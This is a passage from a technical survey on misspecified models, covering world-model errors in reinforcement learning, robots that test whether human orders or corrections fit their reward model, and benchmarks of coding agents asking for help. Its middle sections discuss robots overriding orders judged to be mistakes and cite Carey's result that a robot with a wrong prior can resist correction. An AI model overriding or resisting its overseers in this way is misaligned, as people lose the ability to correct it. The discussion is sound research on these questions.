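*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …].

If no reward exceeds *R*, no value exceeds *R*/(1 − *γ*). The number 1/(1 − *γ*) is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. It is 10 at *γ* = 0.9 and 100 at *γ* = 0.99.

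### Background detail

Suppose a warehouse robot's camera can see a faulty lamp. The model predicts that the lamp will be off in 10% of frames, independently of everything else, but it is off in 11%. Pearson's chi-square test at the 5% level would reject the model half the time after about 3,500 frames, which is less than six minutes of video at ten frames a second. A camera image contains thousands of details like this that don't affect a plan for moving boxes, so a test of the whole image will always find something wrong.

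Background detail also affects training. Designers usually fit a world model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on pixels this way penalises errors in every detail of the image, including details unrelated to the reward. A model of limited size may then represent the lamp well and the boxes badly.

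### The simulation lemma

Some errors do affect the plan, and the simulation lemma, introduced by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002, gives an upper bound on the harm they can do. The version here assumes that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and *R*, and follows one fixed policy. It also assumes that, for every state, the model's probabilities for the next state are within total variation distance *d* of the true ones. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For fault rates of 1% and 1.1%, it is 0.001.

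Let *V* be the true value of the policy and *W* its value according to the model. Write *PV* for the average of *V* over the true next states, and *QV* for its average over the model's next states. A state's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of what follows, so

*V* = *r* + *γPV* and *W* = *r* + *γQW*.

Subtracting, and then adding and subtracting *γPW*, gives

*V* − *W* = *γP*(*V* − *W*) + *γ*(*P* − *Q*)*W*.

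Let Δ be the largest gap between *V* and *W* in any state. An average of such gaps can't exceed Δ, so *γP*(*V* − *W*) is at most *γ*Δ. The difference between *P* and *Q* amounts to moving a probability of at most *d* from some next states to others, and the values of two states differ by at most *R*/(1 − *γ*). So *γ*(*P* − *Q*)*W* is at most *γdR*/(1 − *γ*). Therefore Δ ≤ *γ*Δ + *γdR*/(1 − *γ*), and solving for Δ gives

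Δ ≤ *γRd*/(1 − *γ*)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improved on this. The argument above lets the model misplace a further *d* of probability at every step, so over a long horizon it can misplace more than all of it. They instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which after *t* steps is at least (1 − *d*)^*t*. The value error is then at most

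*R*/(1 − *γ*) − *R*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *d*)).

The table compares the two limits for *d* = 0.001 and *R* = 1.

| Discount factor | Maximum value | Limit from the simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

Lobel and Parr's limit cannot be lowered in general, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step forever, but its model predicts a 0.1% chance per step of a permanent breakdown. At *γ* = 0.99, the robot's value is 100, but the model's estimate is 91.

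An error of 0.001 was harmless when the agent approved shipments one at a time, but over an effective horizon of 100 steps it can distort a value by 9% of the maximum. For the lemma to guarantee a value error below 1% of the maximum, *d* must be below about 0.0011 at *γ* = 0.9 and 0.0001 at *γ* = 0.99. By the square rule for chi-square tests, detecting an error of the same kind but a tenth of the size takes about 100 times as much data. A tolerance that suits single decisions can therefore be far too loose for a long plan, and checking the stricter one may take an impractical amount of data.

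But the lemma describes the worst case. If the predicted breakdown lasted one step instead of forever, the value error at *γ* = 0.99 would fall from 9 to about 0.1. The distance *d* would not change, because it measures how much probability the model misplaces but not whether the consequences last.

Lobel and Parr also extend the limit from judging one policy to choosing among many. The model's value estimate may be up to Δ too high for the policy it ranks first and up to Δ too low for the best policy. The excess loss from planning with the model is therefore at most 2Δ, or about 18 out of 100 at *γ* = 0.99.

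### Comparing values instead of states

Since the general limit is already as low as it can be, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from what the model learns to get right. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a way to do this. They considered it overkill to estimate all the probabilities without regard to the decision. For each state and action in the data, their loss is

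max over *V* in a chosen set of (*QV* − *PV*)².

The set contains functions that might be the value function. If none of them depends on the lamp, an error about the lamp does not matter. An error about a permanent breakdown matters a lot, because a working robot and a broken one have very different values.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines this idea formally. For a policy and a function *v*, planning repeatedly computes the Bellman update *r* + *γPv*. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same results from either model.

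Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can select a model that is not value equivalent to the real environment, even when a value-equivalent model is available. They also argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. MuZero's training penalises errors in predicted value and does not require the model to reproduce the screen.

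### Likelihood and reward

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well a model's likelihood predicts the reward earned by using it for control. They collected 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal, and used each to control the system it modeled. Models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward when likelihood was measured on data from expert runs, but there was no clear relationship when it was measured on data covering the whole range of states.

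They also tried to damage a model without lowering its likelihood. They started with a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward dropped to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce this particular change, but the result shows that a likelihood score can't rule out such a model.

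Value-aware losses at first brought little improvement in practice, and *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to explain why. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues found that the usual form of these losses, including MuZero's, is flawed when the model is probabilistic. During training, the loss compares the value of one next state drawn from the model with the value of the state that actually followed.

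Suppose the next state has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. A state drawn from a correct model will differ from the actual one 48% of the time, for an average squared error in value of 48. A model that always predicts the good state is wrong 40% of the time, for an average of 40. Training on this error therefore favours the overconfident model, which puts the expected value at 10 instead of 6. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several states from the model and subtracting the variance of their values. That variance is 24 for the correct model and 0 for the overconfident one, so the corrected losses are 24 and 40. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values correctly one step ahead, which supports the common practice of using one.

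### Errors that all plans share

Recent models predict video or a compressed representation of it. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models by letting agents act on their predictions. In one task, an agent moved around a building to identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded 50% of the time without a world model and 65% with the best one. Success depended more on whether the predicted video followed the agent's actions than on whether the images looked realistic. A video generator with 13 billion parameters raised the success rate to 58%, which was no higher than the rate with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator.

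A planner only compares plans, so a large error doesn't change its choice if it affects every plan equally. Suppose the planner wants the faster of two plans, which would really take 10 and 12 minutes. With a model that predicts 20 and 22 minutes, it still picks the faster plan, although each prediction is off by 10 minutes. It would pick the slower plan with a model that predicts 11.5 and 11 minutes, even though those predictions are off by only 1.5 minutes and 1 minute.

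Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured how common this is. In each of four tasks, they ran 300 candidate action sequences in a simulator from each of 256 starting points. They split each model's prediction error into the average error, which all candidates share, and the error in the predicted differences between candidates. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task.

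They used the simulator to correct either the shared error or the differences, leaving the other in place, to find out which mattered. In six of the 14 combinations, correcting the differences led to better rankings and choices than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total error. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better in any of the 16. But it was better on two tasks in a separate experiment with another model, so a designer can't simply ignore the shared error. It can matter because, when the planner looks for the predicted outcome closest to a goal, shifting every prediction has the same effect as moving the goal.

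Min and colleagues also report results for a model that makes predictions in a representation it learns itself. The model needs a term in its loss to keep the representations of different states apart. Without that term, the prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, because nearly identical representations are easy to predict, but the agent's success rate fell on every task.

In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measure the prediction error that can change which plan a planner chooses. Adding a constant to all predicted costs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which plan has the lowest predicted cost. They therefore shift and rescale the predictions to fit the true costs as closely as possible. The largest remaining error is the decision-relevant residual, and the chosen plan's true cost exceeds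 the best plan's by at most twice this residual. If the best plan's true cost is lower than every other plan's by more than twice the residual, the planner is certain to choose it.

In one comparison, further training cut prediction error by 23% for both a model of pushing a T-shaped block and a model of moving a cube. A version of the residual based on average errors fell by 19% for the block but only 3% for the cube. On new test cases, the training closed 57% of the gap between choices made with the block model and choices made with the true outcomes. For the cube model it closed 8%, which could have been chance. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, better choices correlated more strongly with reductions in the residual (rank correlation 0.82) than with reductions in squared error (0.61).

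The residual is a good example of a decision-relevant check, but calculating it requires the true outcome of every candidate plan. Lu and colleagues could get these from a simulator. A warehouse robot observes only the outcome of the plan it carries out, so its designer would have to estimate the residual in a simulator or on a test site and hope it is similar in the warehouse.

Imperfect predictions can still be useful for planning. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent playing text games scored 66.4% when it chose actions by their predicted consequences, 70.4% when it used the true consequences, and about 57% when it used a majority vote. The predictions therefore gave about 70% of the improvement over voting that the true consequences gave. Designers may also be able to tell in advance where a model will work. *The Planning Limits of Latent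 World Models* (2026) used an offline measure, the "plannable range", to forecast whether a planner would succeed on eight additional tasks, and seven forecasts were correct. There is less evidence on whether a robot should use a world model at all. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) found no group of benchmarks that compares, one capability at a time, robots that plan with matched robots that act directly.

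### Worse predictions, better decisions

The same mismatch occurs when there is only one step. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company that ships goods over 100 routes and predicts the cost of each from 60 pieces of information, using 80 past examples. Every method predicted costs with a linear formula, but the true costs followed a fourth-degree polynomial, so all the models were misspecified.

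Tan and colleagues trained their predictor on the cost of the shipping plans it led to. To guard against prediction errors, they also added a penalty on plans that rely too heavily on a few routes. Their method predicted costs less accurately than an existing method that also trains on decisions, but its plans were cheaper. The advantage grew as the true costs became less linear, and when they were linear the two methods did about equally well. In a similar experiment with investment portfolios, the new method generally made worse predictions and equally good or better decisions.

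These experiments used artificial data. Training on decisions is also not always best. Tan and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Adam Elmachtoub and co-authors that favours ordinary fitting when the true model is among the candidates and data is plentiful. The case for training on decisions is strongest when the model is known to be wrong.

### When the values are wrong too

A value-aware loss needs a value function, and the agent often computes that function with the same flawed model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive down a staircase unharmed. The calculated values will be similar at the top and the bottom. Because the loss relies on those values, it will barely penalise errors about which side of the edge the robot ends up on.

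Farahmand and colleagues' loss is less exposed to this because it uses the worst case over a set of functions instead of relying on a single estimate. But the set has to contain a function close to the true value function, and enlarging the set makes the loss more like a general-purpose distance. If the set contains every function that changes no faster than a given rate, the loss is proportional to the square of the Wasserstein distance, according to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it counts errors about the lamp unless the designer decides which differences between states matter.

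Voelcker and colleagues show that MuZero's loss has this problem. When the environment is random, the loss can lead to the wrong value function even if the agent has a perfect model. They recommend training the model with the corrected loss and learning the values separately by a standard method. This removes the bias, but a robot that has never been near the stairs still has no data on them.

Min and colleagues found a similar failure in the planner's scoring. When they replaced the predicted outcomes with the real ones on the cube task, the planner's scores still did not rank the plans usefully for any of five types of model, so a better world model could not have helped. They found this by measuring the cube's actual final position, which did not depend on the model or its representation.

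### A new task

An error that is harmless today can matter when the agent's task changes. Suppose the warehouse starts using the lamp to warn of approaching forklifts. A model trained only on the value of moving boxes may not represent the lamp at all, while a model trained by likelihood would still predict it to within a percentage point.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities involve 360 free numbers. If a model has to give correct updates for four independent policies and five independent value functions, at most 200 of those numbers remain free, and with ten independent value functions none do.

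The proof shows that old errors can become relevant, but not how much loss they will cause. A designer has to either repeat the check whenever the reward changes, just as a new inspection price required a new tolerance for the shipments, or use a check that covers many losses at once, like the strictest measures for hospital scores. The broader check generally takes more data.

### Planning towards the model's mistakes

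The most serious objection for an agent that acts on its own is that planning favours plans the model overrates. If ten plans are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed, the plan that looks best will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. With 100 plans, the figure is 2.5. The worst-case reweighting used for the vaccination decision guards against losses the model misses, but an ordinary planner favours plans with such losses.

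Lu and colleagues found signs of this when they gave the planner more candidates. Its choices soon stopped improving, although choices based on the true outcomes kept getting better. Average accuracy on past data won't reveal the problem, because the planner can move to states where the agent has little data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma for this situation, in which the value error depends on both the model's error on the data and how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

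*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitability is nearly unavoidable. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. Over any range of policies whose action probabilities can vary continuously, a model reverses the order of some pair unless its ranking matches the true one exactly or it gives every policy the same value. This holds even if the agent considers only near-optimal policies. Requiring a correct ranking of every pair would therefore reject practically every model, much as Berkson's test does.

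The paper's solution is again a tolerance. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer accepts a reversal unless the model and reality each favour their preferred policy by more than *ε*. Then no unacceptable reversal can occur if the effective horizon is at most

½[1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*d*)],

which is slightly more than √(*ε*/*d*). With *d* = 0.001 and a tolerance equal to one step's maximum reward, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. Extending it to about 300 steps would require a model 100 times as accurate. The formula gives a designer a reason to shorten the agent's plans when the model is poor, but *d* is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried.

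Combining several models also helps, because a plan that exploits an error in one may score poorly in the others. Lu and colleagues averaged plan scores from three versions of a model trained with different random seeds, and added a penalty when the scores differed. On the block-pushing task, success rose from 89.6% with a single version to 92.0%. Using a single version to score three times as many plans gave only 89.3%, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. Across nine comparisons planned in advance, however, the average improvement was only half a percentage point.

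An agent could also defer when its models disagree about a plan, but this would miss errors that the models share. For example, the robot would not ask for help if all three models wrongly predicted that the stairs were safe. By Lu and colleagues' measure, versions trained by the same method shared at least 72% of their error about the best plans.

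## Robots that check whether a person's input fits their model

The warehouse robot knew its reward and only had to learn how the world responds to its actions. A household robot also has to learn what its owner wants. It usually assumes the owner cares about a fixed list of features, such as the arm's speed or a cup's distance from a laptop, and estimates how much weight the owner gives each. If the owner cares about something that isn't on the list, the model is misspecified, and no choice of weights will describe what the owner wants.

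Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed two checks for this error. Each one changes how much the robot relies on its own estimate.

### Orders that a robot may disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order in every round and then chooses its own action. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. The person knows the weights and the robot doesn't. The person also makes mistakes, and orders an action with a probability proportional to

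e^(reward/noise level).

In the simulations the noise level is 2, so the person is about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 less.

An obedient robot repeats all of the person's mistakes, but one that estimates the weights from past orders can recognise an odd order as a probable mistake and do something better. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is right, the best robot of this kind earns at least as much on average as an obedient one, and strictly more unless the person never errs. The eventual gain is larger with people who make more mistakes, although the robot takes longer to learn from them.

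A missing feature can reverse this result. Suppose the owner sends the robot the long way round because the short route is wet, but the robot's model includes only distance, not wet floors. The robot will treat the order as a mistake and take the short route. In the simulations, robots with missing features could perform worse than obedient ones. Irrelevant extra features did less harm. Robots with them still outperformed the obedient robot, and they obeyed more often than they would have with exactly the right features.

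### A trial period of obedience

The check uses a property of maximum-likelihood estimation, in which the robot picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. After a single order, such a robot can usually find weights that make the ordered action best, so it follows the order. The exception is an action that no weights could make best. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best when the two weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best when they add up to less. The middle action never beats both of the others, so a robot ordered to take it has some reason to doubt its list of features.

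The robot therefore goes through a trial period:

1. Obey every order for *B* rounds.
2. For each of those rounds, estimate the weights from that round's order alone, and note whether the best action under the estimate is the one the person ordered.
3. Calculate the share of rounds in which it is.
4. If the share is below 1 − *ε*, stay obedient. If it is above, start acting on the weights estimated from all the orders so far.

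Milli and colleagues tested this with ten actions, ten features and a trial of ten orders. The robot with the check earned more than the same robot without it when features were missing, and did equally well when none were.

The check would not work for a robot that starts with a prior distribution over the weights, even though that robot is best when the model is right. If its prior strongly favours short routes, it may override a first order to take a long one, even with a complete list of features. The share in step 3 therefore can't be used to tell whether the robot disobeyed because of its prior or because of a missing feature. Maximum likelihood has no prior, so only an order that the features cannot explain lowers the share. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot would follow the first order if at least one robot that acts on estimated weights would.

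The check detects less as the robot knows more features. With ten actions and one known feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best, so an order picked at random would pass one time in five. With two known features, it would pass about 55% of the time. With nine or more, each action is best under some weights, so every order passes. A robot that knew nine features out of ten would therefore find no misfit even if the person cared only about the tenth.

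### A wrong estimate of the person's rationality

The same robot can safely ignore a different error. Suppose it assumes a noise level of 4 when the true level is 2. The probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by the noise level, so the robot's estimated weights are exactly twice what they would be with the right noise level. This doubles the estimated reward of every action but doesn't change their ranking, so the robot acts the same way. It also predicts the same orders with the same probabilities, so no number of orders could reveal the error.

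This holds only without a prior. A prior fixes the scale of the weights, so a robot that overestimates the noise relies too little on the orders and too much on the prior. Later experiments with Bayesian methods also show that misestimating the noise matters. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a Bayesian method on simulated demonstrators ranging from random to optimal, and varied how rational the method assumed they were. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed the demonstrators were less rational than they were.

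*The Veto Variable* (2026) compares Milli and colleagues' result with an objection by Ryan Carey. In some theoretical models, a robot has an incentive to accept correction because it is unsure of its objective and treats the person as a source of information about that objective. Carey showed that a robot can still resist correction if its prior about the person's rationality or values is wrong. Whether a designer can ignore an error about rationality therefore depends on how the robot makes its estimate.

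### Situational confidence

The second check measures fit by the scale of the robot's estimate, which Milli's robot discards. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced this check for people who push a robot's arm to correct it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task.

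Write Φ(*x*) for the feature totals along a path *x*, and *θ* for the weights. The features now measure costs, so the person prefers paths with a low total. The robot assumes that the probability of a demonstration is

*P*(*x* | *θ*, *β*) = e^(−*βθ*·Φ(*x*)) / (sum of the same expression over all possible paths).

At *β* = 0 the person moves at random, and at a very high *β* the person is almost perfectly efficient. (This is the reverse of Milli's noise level, which is high for random behaviour.) Most methods fix *β* in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights, using Bayes' rule:

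new belief in (*θ*, *β*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *θ*, *β*) × old belief in (*θ*, *β*).

The weights *θ* must have length 1, because otherwise doubling them and halving *β* would give the same probabilities, and the value of *β* would mean nothing. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the robot's belief concentrates on those weights and a high *β*. If none does, the belief spreads over all the weights at low values of *β*. The robot flags the demonstration when the most probable *β* is below a threshold *ε* for every set of weights.

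The full calculation is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections the robot uses a shortcut. It works out the smallest push *v* that would have changed its known features by as much as the actual push *u* did, and estimates

*β* = *k* / (2*λ*(|*u*|² − |*v*|²)),

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push (7 for an arm with seven joints) and *λ* is the weight on effort. Take *λ* = 1 and suppose that |*v*|² is 4. If |*u*|² is 5, the person pushed almost straight towards the change that the robot noticed, and *β* is 3.5. If |*u*|² is 18, most of the effort went in some other direction, and *β* is 0.25. The person was probably trying to change something else.

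The robot then revises its weights by

new *θ* = old *θ* − *αw*(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)),

where *α* sets the speed of learning and *w*, between 0 and 1, is in effect the probability that the robot's features explain the push. Ordinary methods set *w* to 1. Bobu and colleagues calculate it from *β*, after recording pushes from people whose intentions they knew. At *w* = 0.1 the robot learns about a tenth as much from the push as an ordinary method would, and at *w* = 0 it learns nothing.

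### Twelve people and a coffee cup

For the demonstrations, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot know the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
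| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | In some cases, high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, the right weights from all 12 |

The failure in the third row occurred because some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot found a good but wrong explanation for these demonstrations. The fourth row shows a milder false alarm. By the robot's measure, the best path drops the cup to the table at once and then moves it along just above the surface, but most people lowered it gradually. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people move. These problems need different remedies, because more demonstrations fixed the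 false alarm in the fourth row but would not add a missing feature to the robot's list.

The laptop demonstrations also show how hard it is to choose *ε*. For one good demonstration, the most probable *β* was 100, the highest value the robot considered. For all 12 together, the most probable *β* was about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. A threshold of 3 would have accepted the single demonstration and flagged the full set, even though the robot identified the right weights with more certainty from the full set.

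In the test of corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm to change a feature they had been told to correct. The estimated *β* was significantly higher when the robot's model included that feature (p = 0.0017). A designer can't work out from this difference in averages how often the robot would misjudge whether its model included the feature behind a particular push.

Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study, again with 12 people, in which the robot learned as it went. It started out carrying the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and participants corrected it by hand. They did this with and without the check, and with the relevant feature either on the robot's list or missing from it. The researchers measured regret, here the gap in features between the robot's final path and the right one, and how much the weights moved around during learning.

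| | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the check (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Wandering of the weights | Less with the check (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the check, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. This makes sense, because the check keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person meant. The left-hand column is good evidence that the check helps when a feature is missing, but the right-hand column is weaker evidence that it does no harm otherwise. Showing that it does no harm would take an equivalence test.

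### Two opposite fallbacks

When Milli's robot finds that it can't explain the person's orders, it obeys them. When Bobu's robot can't explain a push, it learns little or nothing from it and goes back to the path it had planned for its earlier objective.

Which is better depends on what the person was trying to say. In the 2018 paper's opening example, a woman pushes the arm because it is too close to her, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Without the check, it wrongly learns to stay low because the push also moved the cup nearer the table. With the check, it avoids this mistake but returns to the path she objected to, so she has to push again. If the arm were carrying a knife, ignoring her would be the more dangerous error. Bobu and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, but suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification,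 and that a robot carrying out a task near someone could discard the input.

### How a richer model hides a misfit

Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few, because extra features make it more obedient. But extra features also make the trial period less informative, and with ten actions and nine features the robot can explain any single order. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their own method. A richer set of hypotheses may always contain one that explains the input fairly well, so the robot mistakes a misfit for slight noise in the person's movements.

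They expect more data, and more varied data, to fix this. One set of weights may explain a demonstration that happens to avoid the laptop, but it will fail on others that pass close to the laptop. In their third scenario, combining all 12 demonstrations did lower the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation. A large neural network, though, could need far more demonstrations than any owner would give. Milli's check does not benefit from variety in the same way, because it tests each order separately and does not test whether a single set of weights could explain them all.

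### Setting the threshold from the cost of deferring

Milli and colleagues say only that their threshold, *ε*, should be small. Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating theirs on a few simulated paths, which helps to separate input the model explains from input it doesn't. Neither threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be.

The calculation for Milli's robot is simple, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose one robot in five is missing an important feature. A robot with a complete list of features can explain 98% of single orders, and one with a missing feature can explain 80%. Acting on a complete model gains 1 unit more per order than obeying, and acting on an incomplete model loses some other amount per order. After a trial of ten orders, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a feature is missing, and the robot should act on its model only if the expected gain exceeds the expected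 loss.

| Unexplained orders out of ten | Chance that a feature is missing | Act if the loss per order is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 30 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.2 |

If the loss is 2, the robot can tolerate one unexplained order, so *ε* should be between 0.1 and 0.2. If the loss is 10, it should act only after a perfect trial, so *ε* should be below 0.1. If the loss is 50, ten orders are too few whatever the result. A perfect trial of 20 orders would raise the limit to about 230, but a third of the robots with complete lists would fail it.

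Whether the robot should act also depends on the check's power to detect a missing feature. If a robot has so many features that it can explain every order whether or not an important feature is missing, the chance that one is missing stays at one in five even after a perfect trial. The robot should then act only if the loss is below 4. A designer who ignored the check's power would give the most freedom to the robot whose check is least informative.

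In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) derives thresholds from losses in this way for robots that take instructions through a language model, and reports that no earlier robot system had done so for all of its thresholds. The operator fills in a table of losses for executing, questioning or refusing an instruction that is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. If the losses are 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about it and 1 for asking about a clear one, a robot given an instruction that is either clear or unsafe should execute it only if the probability that it is clear is at least 18/19, or about 95%. Raising the loss of 20 to 100 raises the threshold to 99% without any retraining.

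In tests on written household instructions, the system's average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the test sets. In two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, its loss was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. The method still relies on its estimated probabilities and on the four conditions covering every case, so it complements but does not replace a check for misspecification.

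A model's stated confidence may not supply those probabilities. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested whether robot models can detect when their sensor data reveal the cause of a failure. One model gave a confidence of 50 for every failed grasp, and another gave 100 every time, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. No threshold on these scores could separate the cases where the robot should ask from those where it should not.

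### What to do after the alarm

In most later work, a robot that detects a poor fit asks the person for what its model lacks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), a robot that can't explain a correction asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to the far side of the table. The robot learns the feature from a few such movements and adds it to its list. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends this to people who teach each feature separately before showing the whole task.

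*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person correct the robot by moving an object instead of the arm. Pushing the arm changes its distance from everything at once, which is why a push meant to keep it away from a person looked like one meant to keep it away from a laptop. If the person moves only the laptop and the arm's path stays fixed, only the laptop can explain the correction.

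Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single *β* with one for each feature. People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady across demonstrations. If a feature varies widely, the person may have neglected it or may not care about it, and the demonstrations alone cannot show which. The robot therefore names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people, the robot's score on a normalised scale rose by 0.021 after such a request. It fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when it first showed the person what it had learned. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result supports explaining the request, not the method of detecting neglected features.

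*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same team of Merker, Walker and Bobu, describes a less demanding way to ask. The robot shows two possible paths that differ in the neglected feature, and the person picks one. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. Both of the team's methods assume that the robot already has a list containing every feature that matters. They repair weak teaching about known features, whereas Milli's and Bobu's checks look for missing features.

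A robot can also go wrong when the person's input fits its model perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block on the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants, but it is one of two equally good moves for the other shape. If the robot's belief in the right shape is *b* before the move, then afterwards it is at most

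2*b*/(1 + *b*).

At *b* = 0.3 this is 0.46, so the robot still favours the wrong shape and completes it. The person cannot prevent this whenever *b* is below one third. A check on fit would not detect the problem, because the person's move is sensible under both hypotheses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to communicate. Someone who wanted the other shape would have made the move that, once the robot had responded, suited only that shape. The robot can therefore read a block on the side as a signal and build the right shape.

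## Language-model agents: what asking too often costs

A household robot that asks its owner an occasional question will probably get an attentive answer. A coding agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon, and by the end the person may be approving requests without reading them. The basic rule for deferring assumes a fixed penalty for asking and a fallback of fixed quality, so it doesn't account for this effect.

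A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model and tools to carry out a task, for example by editing files, running commands or sending emails. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure when such agents ask a person, how often they ask and how useful their questions are. A designer needs to know how often agents ask and how useful their questions are to estimate the drawbacks of deferring to a person. The benchmarks don't measure whether an agent has tested its own model of the task, and an agent could do well on them without any such test.

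### Asking for missing information

HiL-Bench, from the company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice that they lack a fact they can neither find nor guess. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, describe 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents usually discover the gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 11% when it could read the tasks and not explore the databases.

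The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. If a question targets one of the gaps, the colleague supplies the missing information, and otherwise it replies only that the question is irrelevant. The score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

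An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that asks two good questions and misses the other three gaps scores 57%, although it will almost certainly fail the task. The score falls with both kinds of error, but it doesn't measure how much harm a question or a failed task does.

The table gives the April results for database queries, which have four gaps on average. A model counts as solving a task if it succeeds at least once in three tries.

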